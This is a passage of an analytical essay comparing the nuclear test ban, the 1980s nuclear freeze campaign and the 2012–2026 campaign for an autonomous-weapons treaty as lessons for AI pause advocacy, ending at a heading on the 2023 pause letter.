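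In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia also threatened to resume testing, Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. The US energy secretary quickly denied that any explosions were planned, and none had followed by late September 2026. Trump justified the order by claiming that other countries were already testing, which Russia and China deny. He felt a need to excuse breaking the norm, and Finnemore and Sikkink describe such a need as a sign that a norm still has force.

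### An early call and an early vote

Stevenson's proposal and the 1999 vote both failed, but the United States had stopped testing within two years of Stevenson's defeat, while the Senate has not voted on the treaty again in the 27 years since it rejected it. Two cases prove little, especially since Soviet diplomacy helped the first effort and bitter partisanship hurt the second. Still, there are good reasons to expect a binding vote to carry more risk than a campaign proposal.

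A campaigner whose appeal fails can change the terms and try again. Khrushchev repeatedly rejected the limited ban before accepting it. A vote, by contrast, forces undecided people to take sides. Richard Lugar, a Republican respected on foreign policy, complained in 1999 that many senators knew little about the treaty, then voted against it. A failed appeal would have left him uncommitted. Opponents who control the calendar can also schedule a vote when a bill or treaty is weakest, but they cannot easily control the timing of a speech.

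Nearly all of the 51 senators who voted against the treaty have since left the Senate, so their votes matter less now, and continuing Republican opposition probably explains more of the deadlock than embarrassment about 1999. Biden warned in the closing debate that the vote was really about "ending the regime of arms control", according to the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999). His warning was too pessimistic, since the Senate approved the New START arms control treaty in 2010.

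The 1963 Senate vote is a better comparison, because it also concerned a nuclear test ban and required a two-thirds majority. Kennedy had dealt with the military's objections before that vote, while Clinton's officials were still looking for Republican allies after the date was fixed. Supporters of a treaty can make a public appeal for it and count Senate votes separately. The Democrats in 1999 based their strategy on the appeal, which left them unable to refuse a vote they were going to lose.

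### The four questions

1. **What blocked adoption?** In 1954 the nuclear powers wanted to keep testing. From 1958 the main obstacle was inspection of underground tests, which the 1963 treaty avoided. In 1996 India blocked consensus, and in 1999 the treaty's supporters were far short of two thirds of the Senate.
2. **What grew afterwards?** Public concern, expert knowledge of detection and a limited proposal were all in place by the time the Cuban missile crisis made leaders want an agreement. The later treaty produced a monitoring network and a norm that nearly every country has observed since 1998.
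3. **What costs followed?** Stevenson lost some standing, and his proposal may have delayed a moratorium by up to two years. The 1963 treaty probably took some energy out of the campaign for a full ban. The 1999 defeat was costlier, because it set back American ratification and gave other holdouts an excuse.
4. **What else could explain the outcome?** Fallout would have frightened people without Nehru or Stevenson, and worries about China helped to bring about the 1963 treaty. The end of the Cold War made the 1996 treaty possible. Several of the states that still keep it out of force have security reasons of their own.

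## The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s

By 1980 the superpowers had been testing nuclear weapons underground for 17 years, and each had enough warheads to destroy the other many times over. That April Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher in Massachusetts, published a four-page paper, the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft for delivering them. Neither side would have to stop unless the other did, and each could check on the other. They could negotiate reductions afterwards.

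Like a call to pause AI, the freeze was a simple request to stop where things stood. It polled well, but the Reagan administration rejected it. Unlike an AI pause, Forsberg's proposal concerned two roughly equal powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, which had already signed arms agreements with each other, and the Soviet Union came to endorse the idea.

### The proposal and its critics

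Several peace groups already wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons, even if the Soviet Union did not. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them in December 1979 that most Americans would support a halt if the Soviet Union had to stop too. She wanted a goal that was "simple, effective and bilateral", as quoted in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. The organisers later put their headquarters in St. Louis, well away from the East Coast peace groups, to keep the campaign respectable.

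Forsberg also thought a complete freeze would be easier to verify than a partial one. In *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, an article for *Scientific American*, she proposed checking compliance by satellite and on-site inspection. If all production has to stop, inspectors don't need to tell permitted missiles from forbidden ones. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had made much the same argument about uranium mines. But Forsberg would have let both sides repair old weapons and replace them with identical ones, so inspectors would still have had to make some difficult judgements.

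Critics pressed Forsberg on the details of her freeze proposal. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, written during the campaign, notes that nobody had produced an authoritative text. Some aircraft could carry both nuclear and ordinary bombs, and negotiators would have needed years to agree on how to treat them. The Reagan administration objected that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would keep it there. Forsberg's supporters answered that the two sides were about level, since the Soviet Union had more missiles and the United States more warheads.

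Other critics asked what would follow the freeze, much as Carl Shulman asks what would happen during an AI pause. The proposal left reductions to a second negotiation, and a government satisfied with the frozen levels would have had little reason to agree to cuts. Some supporters of earlier arms treaties feared that the freeze would distract from more promising measures. Others shared those doubts but endorsed the freeze to push President Reagan back into talks.

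### A large majority and few binding votes

Forsberg planned to win over peace groups first, then large interest groups and the general public, and to enter electoral politics last. But local enthusiasts put the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980, to the dismay of the campaign's leaders. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted, including most of those that chose Reagan for president on the same day. The early vote brought the proposal its first real attention.

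On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people attended a rally in New York, the largest political rally in American history up to then. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. Campaign figures reported by Santese (2023), in *The SDI*, give it 11.6 million votes to 7.9 million. Its record between 1980 and 1984 was:

| Date | Who voted | Result |
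|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Western Massachusetts | Passed in 59 of 62 towns |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | Passed in 159 of 180 |
| August 1982 | House of Representatives | Rejected, 204 to 202 |
| Autumn 1982 | Ten states | Passed in nine, all but Arizona |
| May 1983 | House, on an amended text | Passed, 278 to 149 |
| October 1983 | Senate | Set aside, 58 to 40 |
| November 1984 | Presidential election | Reagan beat a pro-freeze Democrat, 59% to 41% |

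None of the votes for the freeze were binding. States and towns have no authority over nuclear weapons, and the House resolution was only a statement of opinion.

The freeze campaign probably changed few minds about the idea of a freeze, since most Americans already supported it. In June 1981, Gallup found 72% support for a US–Soviet agreement to build no more nuclear weapons. Few people could have heard of the campaign by then, since 43% still had not when *Newsweek* asked in March 1982. An AP/NBC poll that April found 74% in favour of a freeze that both sides could verify and 18% against. Five polls in 1983 averaged 72% to 20%, almost the same as six polls in 1982. The campaign gave this existing majority something to vote for and made politicians answer questions about nuclear weapons.

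The steady polls are also evidence on backlash, because the president spent much of 1982 attacking the freeze and public support did not fall.

### How the White House fought back

David Gergen, the White House communications director, recalled that officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". In the spring of 1982, after Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution, the administration set up a group from several departments to counter the campaign. The administration formed this group only because of the proposal, so it was backlash in the strict sense.

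In *A Force to be Reckoned With*, historian Henry Maar describes memos he found at the Reagan library in which the president's staff carefully considered how to respond to the freeze movement. One aide, Red Cavaney, wrote that fully neutralising the movement would be "exceedingly difficult" and advised against mocking its supporters. Another, James Cicconi, argued that the administration could not win over part of the movement without using the word "freeze". Reagan then backed a rival resolution that called for a freeze after both sides had cut their forces to equal levels. The resolution that defeated the freeze in the House that August also put cuts before a freeze.

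Reagan was less restrained than Cavaney had advised. In November 1982 he told reporters that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the campaign, citing two *Reader's Digest* articles. The chair of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had no evidence of Soviet control, and a declassified FBI report confirmed this in March 1983. Soviet praise had not helped the campaign. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had called for a freeze in May 1982, and Reagan kept claiming that Brezhnev had thought of it first.

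On 23 March 1983, a week after the House began debating a new freeze resolution, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against missiles. He said he hoped to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", language closer to a peace campaigner's than to that of his speech two weeks earlier about the Soviet "evil empire". Santese thinks he was partly trying to win over the movement's supporters. Maar adds that the physicist Edward Teller had recommended missile defence in a letter to Reagan in July 1982, partly as a reply to the freeze. The timing and the letter make Santese's explanation plausible, but Reagan also faced a close vote on a new missile that spring and may well have believed in the shield for its own sake.

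Whatever Reagan's motive, the speech hurt the campaign. Activists found it hard to organise people against a research project, and he was now promising to remove the fear that had brought them together. Gallup asked its last question about the freeze in September 1984 and afterwards asked about SDI.

### How politicians absorbed the demand

In the House, opponents of the freeze added many amendments to the resolution. The version that passed in May 1983 still called for an immediate freeze, but it also protected research and improvements to American weapons and would have ended the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. Both sides claimed victory. Soon afterwards, Congress approved money for the MX, a ten-warhead missile that a real freeze would have stopped. A member who voted for both measures could appeal to voters on either side.

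Moderate senators proposed a compromise called the build-down, under which each country would retire two old warheads for every new one. The administration added a version of it to its negotiating position. Kennedy forced a vote on the freeze in October 1983. He expected to lose but wanted every senator on record before an election year.

The campaign saw the problem and that December asked Congress to stop funding warhead and missile tests, as long as the Soviet Union stopped testing too. Members could no longer both support the freeze and vote for the MX missile, and many chose the MX. Much of the earlier support in Congress had depended on the resolution having no consequences.

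The sociologist David Meyer regards this as the normal way American institutions deal with protest. In *Institutionalizing Dissent* (1993), he argues that because the US system divides power among so many bodies, challengers can easily find somewhere to be heard, but then split up and lose force. In a later paper, *How to Save the World*, he argues that success can have the same effect, because people join a mass movement when the normal channels seem closed and go home once politicians appear to be dealing with the problem, even if it remains unsolved. Arms talks are particularly useful to a government facing such a movement, because it can say that it shares the protesters' aims and is pursuing them through negotiation.

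On this account, absorption is partly a defeat and partly how a movement gets results. Maar stresses the defeat, blaming politicians who won elections on the freeze and then weakened it. Truthout's *Reviving the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* adds that some of them rushed the proposal to Congress before the public had fully mobilised. That may be true, but waiting a year would probably have gained little, because the polls barely changed between 1982 and 1983 and the proposal would still have faced a Republican Senate and a hostile president.

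By 1984 the freeze was in the Democratic platform, and the party's candidate, Walter Mondale, lost 49 states. The freeze remained far more popular than Mondale, so his defeat doesn't show that voters rejected it. In September 1983 the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, which made many Americans less willing to trust any agreement with Moscow. Press coverage of the freeze had also declined.

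### Who deserves credit for the 1987 treaty

In December 1987 Reagan and a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Both countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. It was the first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear weapons. Even people who favour disarmament disagree about whether protest contributed much to it. The University of Notre Dame (2025) credits the campaigns of the 1980s with helping to end the arms race. NuclearBan.US's *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty* finds no change in US nuclear policy between 1981 and 1984, and points instead to later boycotts of weapons companies.

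The terms of the treaty date from November 1981, when Reagan proposed the "zero option", an offer to cancel a planned deployment of missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, the historian Lawrence Wittner writes that West European leaders had pressed Reagan to reopen talks on these missiles. Wittner acknowledges in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that some officials have said they chose the offer because they were sure Moscow would refuse it. The White House was then still more worried about protesters in Europe than about those at home, so Europeans deserve more of whatever credit protest is due for the treaty's terms.

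Wittner bases his case for the American campaign on the content and timing of statements by Reagan and his officials. Reagan first declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in April 1982, a few weeks after the freeze resolution reached Congress. In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner also interviewed Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, who remembered the freeze as a threat to both the weapons programme and Reagan's re-election.

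Santese has better evidence, because it was written at the time by people who wanted the freeze to fail. The White House group recommended that Reagan quickly show he was working to reduce the danger of war. He did so in a speech on 9 May 1982 that set out his first proposal for cutting long-range weapons, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) opened in June. Santese concludes that the pressure made Reagan negotiate before he had finished the military build-up he considered a precondition. But an offer made to calm voters may not be serious, and the journalist Strobe Talbott suggested that "STALL" would be a better name for the talks.

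The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf looked for the same pattern across the whole Cold War in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998). He combined a statistical analysis with case studies and found that protest was a significant source of US decisions to seek strategic arms talks. This makes it less likely that 1982 was a coincidence. But Knopf was explaining why governments start talks, not why they sign treaties, and he studied long-range weapons, which the INF Treaty did not cover.

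Those who credit Gorbachev can point out that the Soviet Union did not accept the American offer for about five years. Donaghy recounts in *The Second Cold War* that the United States began deploying its missiles in Europe in late 1983 and the Soviet Union walked out of the arms talks. Gorbachev took power in 1985. His disarmament proposal led to the 1986 Reykjavik summit, which prepared the way for the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*. The treaty seems very unlikely without him.

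Wittner replies that the movement influenced Gorbachev too. Gorbachev often met Western peace campaigners and said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. That statement is some evidence, but he made it to the *Washington Post* in 1988, when he had good reason to flatter Western opinion. Meyer suggests more modestly that Reagan's return to arms control gave Gorbachev room to pursue reforms at home.

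*The INF Treaty* (Nelson and Anderson, 2019) credits deterrence and NATO diplomacy with bringing Moscow into negotiations. The missiles that the protesters had tried to stop gave the West something to trade. A freeze in 1982 would have kept them out of Europe and left about 600 Soviet missiles in place. This is a serious objection to the freeze as a policy, but it does not fully explain the treaty. The Soviets first responded to the deployment by walking out of the talks, and Moscow accepted the terms only under a different leader.

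Several recent biographers argue that Reagan had hated nuclear weapons all along. They can cite his talk of abolishing them and how he kept pursuing abolition even though it horrified his own advisers. Maar objects that Reagan left the details of nuclear policy to aides who detested arms control, and that something must have made him overrule them. The two explanations are largely compatible, since a president with private doubts about nuclear weapons is easier for a movement to push. Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, left him "greatly depressed". Meyer counts such films among the movement's effects.

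*Efficacy of AI Activism*, a forum post on lessons from past protests, gives the movement 20–40% of the influence on Reagan's change of course and 5–15% of the influence on the treaties that followed. The figures are guesses, but the gap between them is sensible because the evidence that protest pushed Reagan into talks is good, while the treaties also needed Gorbachev. Kemper, in *More Than a FREEZE*, likewise thinks it makes little sense to credit the victory to either the movement or the diplomats.

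Many activists did not see the treaty as their victory. A writer in The Nation recalled speaking to German Greens soon after the two governments had agreed on its terms and finding them confused. They had lost the fight over the missiles in 1983 and did not connect the treaty with anything they had done.

### The four questions

1. **What blocked adoption?** Reagan believed that the Soviet Union was ahead and wanted to build more weapons before negotiating. His party controlled the Senate. Public support was already about as high as it could go, so waiting for more of it would not have helped.
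2. **What grew afterwards?** The campaign won endorsements from more than 370 city councils and from one or both chambers of 23 state legislatures. It helped to bring Reagan into arms talks in 1982 and to change how he spoke about nuclear war. In 1987 it merged with an older group to form Peace Action, which became the country's largest grassroots disarmament organisation.
3. **What costs followed?** The White House organised against the campaign and questioned its supporters' loyalty, and members of Congress used a weak resolution as cover for funding new missiles. Losing the freeze did not prevent later arms control. The INF Treaty followed within five years of the Senate vote, and the 1991 START treaty made major cuts in both warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them, whereas *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes the agreements of the 1970s as closer to a "mere freeze". The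 two countries' arsenals fell from about 60,000 warheads in 1986 to about 8,000 in 2018. The worst indirect cost may have been SDI, if the freeze helped to inspire it, because Reagan's refusal to limit the programme prevented a much larger deal at Reykjavik. The governments also went on modernising their weapons, which Forsberg had most wanted to stop.
4. **What else could explain the outcome?** Gorbachev's rise explains the timing of the INF Treaty better than anything the campaign did. European protests, the American missiles and Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons all contributed, and the end of the Cold War made the deeper cuts of the 1990s much easier.

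## The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

In October 2012 several non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek an international ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without direct human intervention. No army relied on these weapons yet, whereas Baruch, Nehru and Forsberg had proposed limits on weapons that governments had already built and tested. The campaign is the longest-running push for a binding treaty on AI, and 130 countries now support one. But countries at a conference in Geneva in November 2026 agreed only to spend two more years on a text that may not be binding.

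### Why campaigners did not wait

Human Rights Watch, one of the founders, published its case for a ban that November. Some armed forces already had partly autonomous weapons, such as ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles, but Human Rights Watch was worried about fully autonomous ones, which experts then thought were 20 to 30 years away. It argued that these weapons could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers, or judge whether an attack's military advantage justified the harm to civilians, as the laws of war require. It also argued that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible if such a weapon killed someone unlawfully.

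A ban on autonomous weapons looked easier to win while no army had to give anything up. The campaigners had an encouraging precedent in lasers designed to blind people permanently, which governments banned in 1995, before any army had brought them into regular use. Landmines were a warning, because armies had laid them for decades before anyone seriously tried to ban them, and by then generals' war plans depended on them.

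Some objections also had nothing to do with how well the technology worked. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) quotes Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, as saying that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral red line, however good the technology becomes. Anyone who accepts that has no reason to wait and see how the weapons perform.

It is hard to define a weapon that does not exist yet. In 2013 a British group, Article 36, suggested asking for "meaningful human control" over each attack, which let diplomats discuss what a person must do instead of having to predict how machines might develop. The phrase caught on, though governments never agreed on how much control it required.

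### Into a forum that decides by consensus

In May 2013 the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, Christof Heyns, asked the Human Rights Council to call for national moratoriums on autonomous weapons. Several governments preferred to discuss them in a disarmament forum. That November, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) accepted a French proposal to hold an informal meeting on the subject the next spring.

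The CCW dates from 1980 and now has 128 member states. Its members add protocols, each with rules for one kind of weapon, and a state is bound only by the protocols it accepts. The forum was attractive because its members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, and because it had produced the ban on blinding lasers.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus in the CCW began as an aspiration and gradually became a requirement (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). The convention's most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, dates from 2003.

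Progress on autonomous weapons was slow. After three years of informal meetings, the members set up a formal group of government experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. At a review conference in 2021, they could not agree to start negotiations. In 2023 they told the experts to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, without saying whether it would be binding.

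### How support grew

Pakistan became the first state to call for a ban, in 2013. The campaign counted five states calling for one in 2014, 19 in 2016, 28 in 2018 and 30 in 2020. Later counts also include states that want binding rules short of a complete ban, so they are not quite comparable with the earlier ones. By the later measure, support passed 90 states in 2023 and 120 by 2025. It stood at 130 in October 2026 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

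Much of the increase came after supporters began raising the subject outside Geneva. In February 2023 Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for a binding treaty in the Belén Communiqué. The Caribbean Community issued its own declaration that September, and West African states followed in Freetown in April 2024. Many of these countries are too small to send specialists to every Geneva meeting, so regional conferences gave them a practical way to take a position.

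Austria and its allies also went to the UN General Assembly, whose disarmament committee has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023:

| Year | What the resolution asked for | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A UN report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | Completion of the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 |
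| 2026 | Negotiations in the CCW on an instrument | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The number in favour has not grown, but the requests became more demanding, so holding the total steady was an achievement. The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the last two. In 2026 the other opponents were Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). That resolution did not require the instrument to be binding, so 130 is a better guide to support for a treaty than 163.

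The expert group's drafts are better evidence of momentum than the votes. They combined a ban on autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully with rules for human control of the rest. In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was good enough to begin negotiations. A year later the group agreed on a "set of elements" for an instrument. The text was weaker than most members wanted because American and Russian delegates had deleted or diluted popular provisions. One person familiar with the talks told the *Washington Post* that it was "death by a thousand paper cuts". Even so, the states that proposed a treaty the following month told negotiators to build on those elements, so this early push produced usable text.

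### The American and Russian case against new law

Both governments say the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Those laws forbid an army from attacking civilians deliberately or attacking indiscriminately, whatever weapons it uses.

The United States has also argued that autonomy can save lives. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, it said that automated systems can help commanders locate civilians, and can also guide munitions more accurately and disarm bombs that miss. A broad ban might therefore prohibit weapons safer than the ones armies use now. Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required that people be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, but not necessarily that they approve every strike. American officials have wanted to spread such practices through voluntary commitments, which a government can accept quickly and revise as the technology changes.

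Russia told the expert group in 2017 that the main problem with the discussion was the lack of working examples of autonomous weapons. It doubted that anyone could clearly distinguish these weapons from the automated systems that armies already had, and warned that restrictions could hold back civilian robotics. Russia accepts that people should control weapons but thinks each state should decide how.

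The American argument is strong against a complete ban but weaker against the experts' drafts, which would have allowed any autonomous weapon that an army could use lawfully and under human control. Existing law also does not specify how much human control is enough, or how long a commander may leave a weapon to search for targets. A voluntary guideline could specify both, but only for governments that chose to follow it.

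Russia's complaint about the lack of examples was reasonable in 2017 and counts against any very early treaty proposal, but it no longer applies to autonomous weapons. In August 2026 the *New York Times* reported civilian deaths in Ukraine from autonomous weapons. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts, though armies have not yet deployed them widely.

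Neither government relies only on legal arguments. Both are developing these weapons and do not want to be restricted. Verification is also a serious difficulty, because an inspector who examined a drone could not be sure that its owner would not later change the software to remove the human operator. Fear of foreign inspectors helped defeat the Baruch Plan, but with autonomous weapons even a state that accepted inspectors might have little evidence of compliance to show them.

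### The Review Conference of November 2026

Treaty supporters saw the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, as their best chance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal by the end of the year. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that ministers and UN officials met at a forum in New York in September and called for negotiations to begin in November. The forum's sponsors included six governments and the institute itself, which campaigns on risks from AI.

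In October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed a negotiating mandate. Experts would meet for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft protocol the same year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the relevant committee, then circulated a slower version, under which experts would meet for 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and produce a draft protocol by the end of the talks.

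The conference nearly failed to start. Russia wanted to confine observers, including the European Union, to a single slot at the end of each day, and to let any member stop that session if a speaker became "politicised". The EU had often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Two smaller CCW meetings had already ended the previous week without adopting their agendas. On the Monday, Russia blocked the main conference's agenda too (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026), so delegates continued informally behind closed doors, without the observers.

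The United States had objected to Russia's conditions, but it did not want a treaty either. It proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Most delegations backed Schialer's timetable, and about a dozen preferred the one-year deadline. At the midpoint, Stop Killer Robots announced a tally in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The most detailed account of what happened next comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, publishes Løvold's newsletter, and some of the details come from unnamed delegates. News agencies' reports agree with it on the outcome. The text changed as follows:

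| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
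| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

On Thursday, opponents offered wording from the 2023 mandate, so accepting it would not have advanced the experts' mandate. By 2 a.m. on Saturday, the majority had stopped insisting on a binding result, but Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind.

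The members announced a deal under which the experts will report in 2028, but left open whether the instrument will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the deal a significant achievement but acknowledged that some would focus on its shortcomings. The Red Cross regretted the outcome and renewed its call for a treaty.

Nakamitsu's view has some merit, because preparing an instrument goes a step beyond listing its possible elements. But that is very little progress for three years' work, and any member can still block the next step.

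### What the veto did and did not prevent

Campaigners say that a few states thwarted the majority, and they are plainly right about the procedure. With 98 states in favour and only 128 members, a majority vote would have produced a mandate.

A new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would not have bound Russia or the United States, since both could have let other countries negotiate it and then declined to join. Instead, they used the convention's consensus rule to stop those countries from making rules for themselves within it. They may have feared the stigma of staying out of a widely accepted treaty, which would suggest that they expect such norms to have some force.

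Countries besides those two also resisted. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats named Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as opponents of binding rules. France wanted a hybrid document, and Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Many of the countries that make advanced weapons were therefore hostile or lukewarm. A campaign can win over most governments without persuading most of those whose behaviour it wants to change.

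The majority also weakened its own position. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots urged states to reject any mandate without a specified outcome, calling such a mandate a waste of resources. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. They could have let the conference fail and used that to justify starting again elsewhere. Because they didn't, reluctant governments can now say that talks are continuing until 2028. Politicians absorbed the freeze campaign similarly, by pointing to arms talks that were already under way.

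### Years lost in Geneva

Only five states wanted a ban in 2014, and a treaty among so few would have been pointless. The campaign's 13 years in the CCW were not wasted, because the forum gave diplomats a reason to learn the subject and gave campaigners regular opportunities to recruit governments.

The criticism is more convincing for the last few years. Only about 60 governments backed the landmine ban seven months before the signing. The campaign against autonomous weapons had more support than that by early 2023, and the failed review conference of 2021 had already made the consensus problem obvious. Supporters could have started drafting their own treaty then, so they may have lost three or four years, and they stand to lose two more if they wait for the experts' next report.

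They had good reason to stay, because an agreement covering the most important armies remained possible as long as Russia and the United States were taking part. American votes for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions made that hope look more realistic than it does now.

### Whether the early start helped opponents

Critics of early campaigns might argue that the long public debate gave the treaty's opponents time to prepare, and the opponents did use it. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference, and American and Russian delegates had become skilled at weakening drafts.

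There is little evidence that the campaign caused any of this, and none of it looks like backlash. The Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomous weapons two days after Human Rights Watch published its report in November 2012, but officials had been working on the policy for well over a year. The war in Ukraine gave armies a much stronger reason to develop autonomous drones, since a drone that can find its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. American votes changed after a new administration took office in 2025, and Russia's complaint about observers concerned the war.

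Delay did favour the opponents, though. Armies would have given up little by accepting a ban in 2013, but by 2026 some of them saw autonomous weapons as essential. This supports having started early, because a campaign that began in 2026 would face the same governments with no draft text and far fewer allies. Even so, an early start helps only if governments agree before they come to value what they would give up, and with autonomous weapons they did not. Governments accepted the 1995 ban on blinding lasers in the same forum, under the same consensus rule, because no major power much wanted the weapon.

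### The landmine treaty and the great powers

Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, said just before the conference that Norway and other countries should prepare a parallel process outside the CCW. Herlofson's model was the 1997 landmine treaty, which also followed a failure in the CCW. In May 1996, the CCW's members agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada invited the governments that wanted a full ban to Ottawa, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to come back and sign a treaty before the end of 1997.

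Austria wrote the first draft, and the final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997. Only states that had endorsed the aim of a ban could participate fully, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States joined late and asked for an exception for mines in Korea, among other changes. The other delegations refused, and the United States stayed out of the treaty. The process took 14 months from Axworthy's invitation to the signing ceremony.

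Supporters got a short, clear ban with no exceptions for particular minefields because they left the great powers out. More than 160 states joined. They have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, the legal trade has almost disappeared, and for many years mines killed or injured far fewer people. The United States did not join, but it hardly used mines for decades.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the mine ban treaty, so they were free to keep their mines. Russia has laid enormous numbers of them in Ukraine since 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty, saying they could not give up a weapon that a hostile neighbour was using. A great power outside an agreement can therefore weaken it even among those who joined. Still, the treaty protected a great many people for a quarter of a century before those decisions,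 and it continues to bind most of the world.

Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban than anti-personnel mines were. Many generals in the 1990s thought they could manage without mines, which were cheap, old and of limited use, whereas armies now expect autonomy to decide battles. France and Britain, whose support was critical to the landmine ban, are lukewarm or hostile this time, and without them a new treaty might include very few of the countries that make the weapons.

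A treaty among 100 states could still be useful without the United States and Russia. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, are easy to buy or even build, including for criminals and other armed groups. The treaty could require each member to control exports and prosecute people who supply such groups. It would do much less to restrain the armies most likely to use these weapons in a large war.

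Supporters could also ask the General Assembly for a mandate, much as Australia took the nuclear test ban there in 1996 after India blocked it. They cannot count on all 163 votes, because this autumn's resolution asked for negotiations inside the CCW, and some governments may have voted for it because it kept the great powers involved. Belgium warned in October that failure would weaken confidence in the convention. Whether Belgium and the other six sponsors now act on that warning will be a better test of the campaign's strength than another count of supporters.

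### The four questions

1. **What blocked adoption?** Too few governments were interested in the first years. Later, Russia and the United States refused binding rules, and the consensus rule let them stop everyone else from negotiating in the CCW. Several other military powers agreed with them.
2. **What grew afterwards?** Support rose from one state to 130, though the later counts use a looser definition. The campaign also helped to produce regional declarations, a shared vocabulary and an agreed, if diluted, set of elements that a treaty could use.
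3. **What costs followed?** Supporters probably stayed in the CCW several years too long, and in 2026 they accepted a weak mandate that makes it harder to leave before 2028. The campaign does not seem to have provoked much new opposition or discredited the governments that backed it.
4. **What else could explain the outcome?** The war in Ukraine made the weapons more valuable and poisoned diplomacy with Russia, and a new administration changed the American vote. The spread of armed drones would have worried many governments without any campaign, so some of the growth in support would probably have come anyway.

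## The 2023 letter calling for a six-month AI pause

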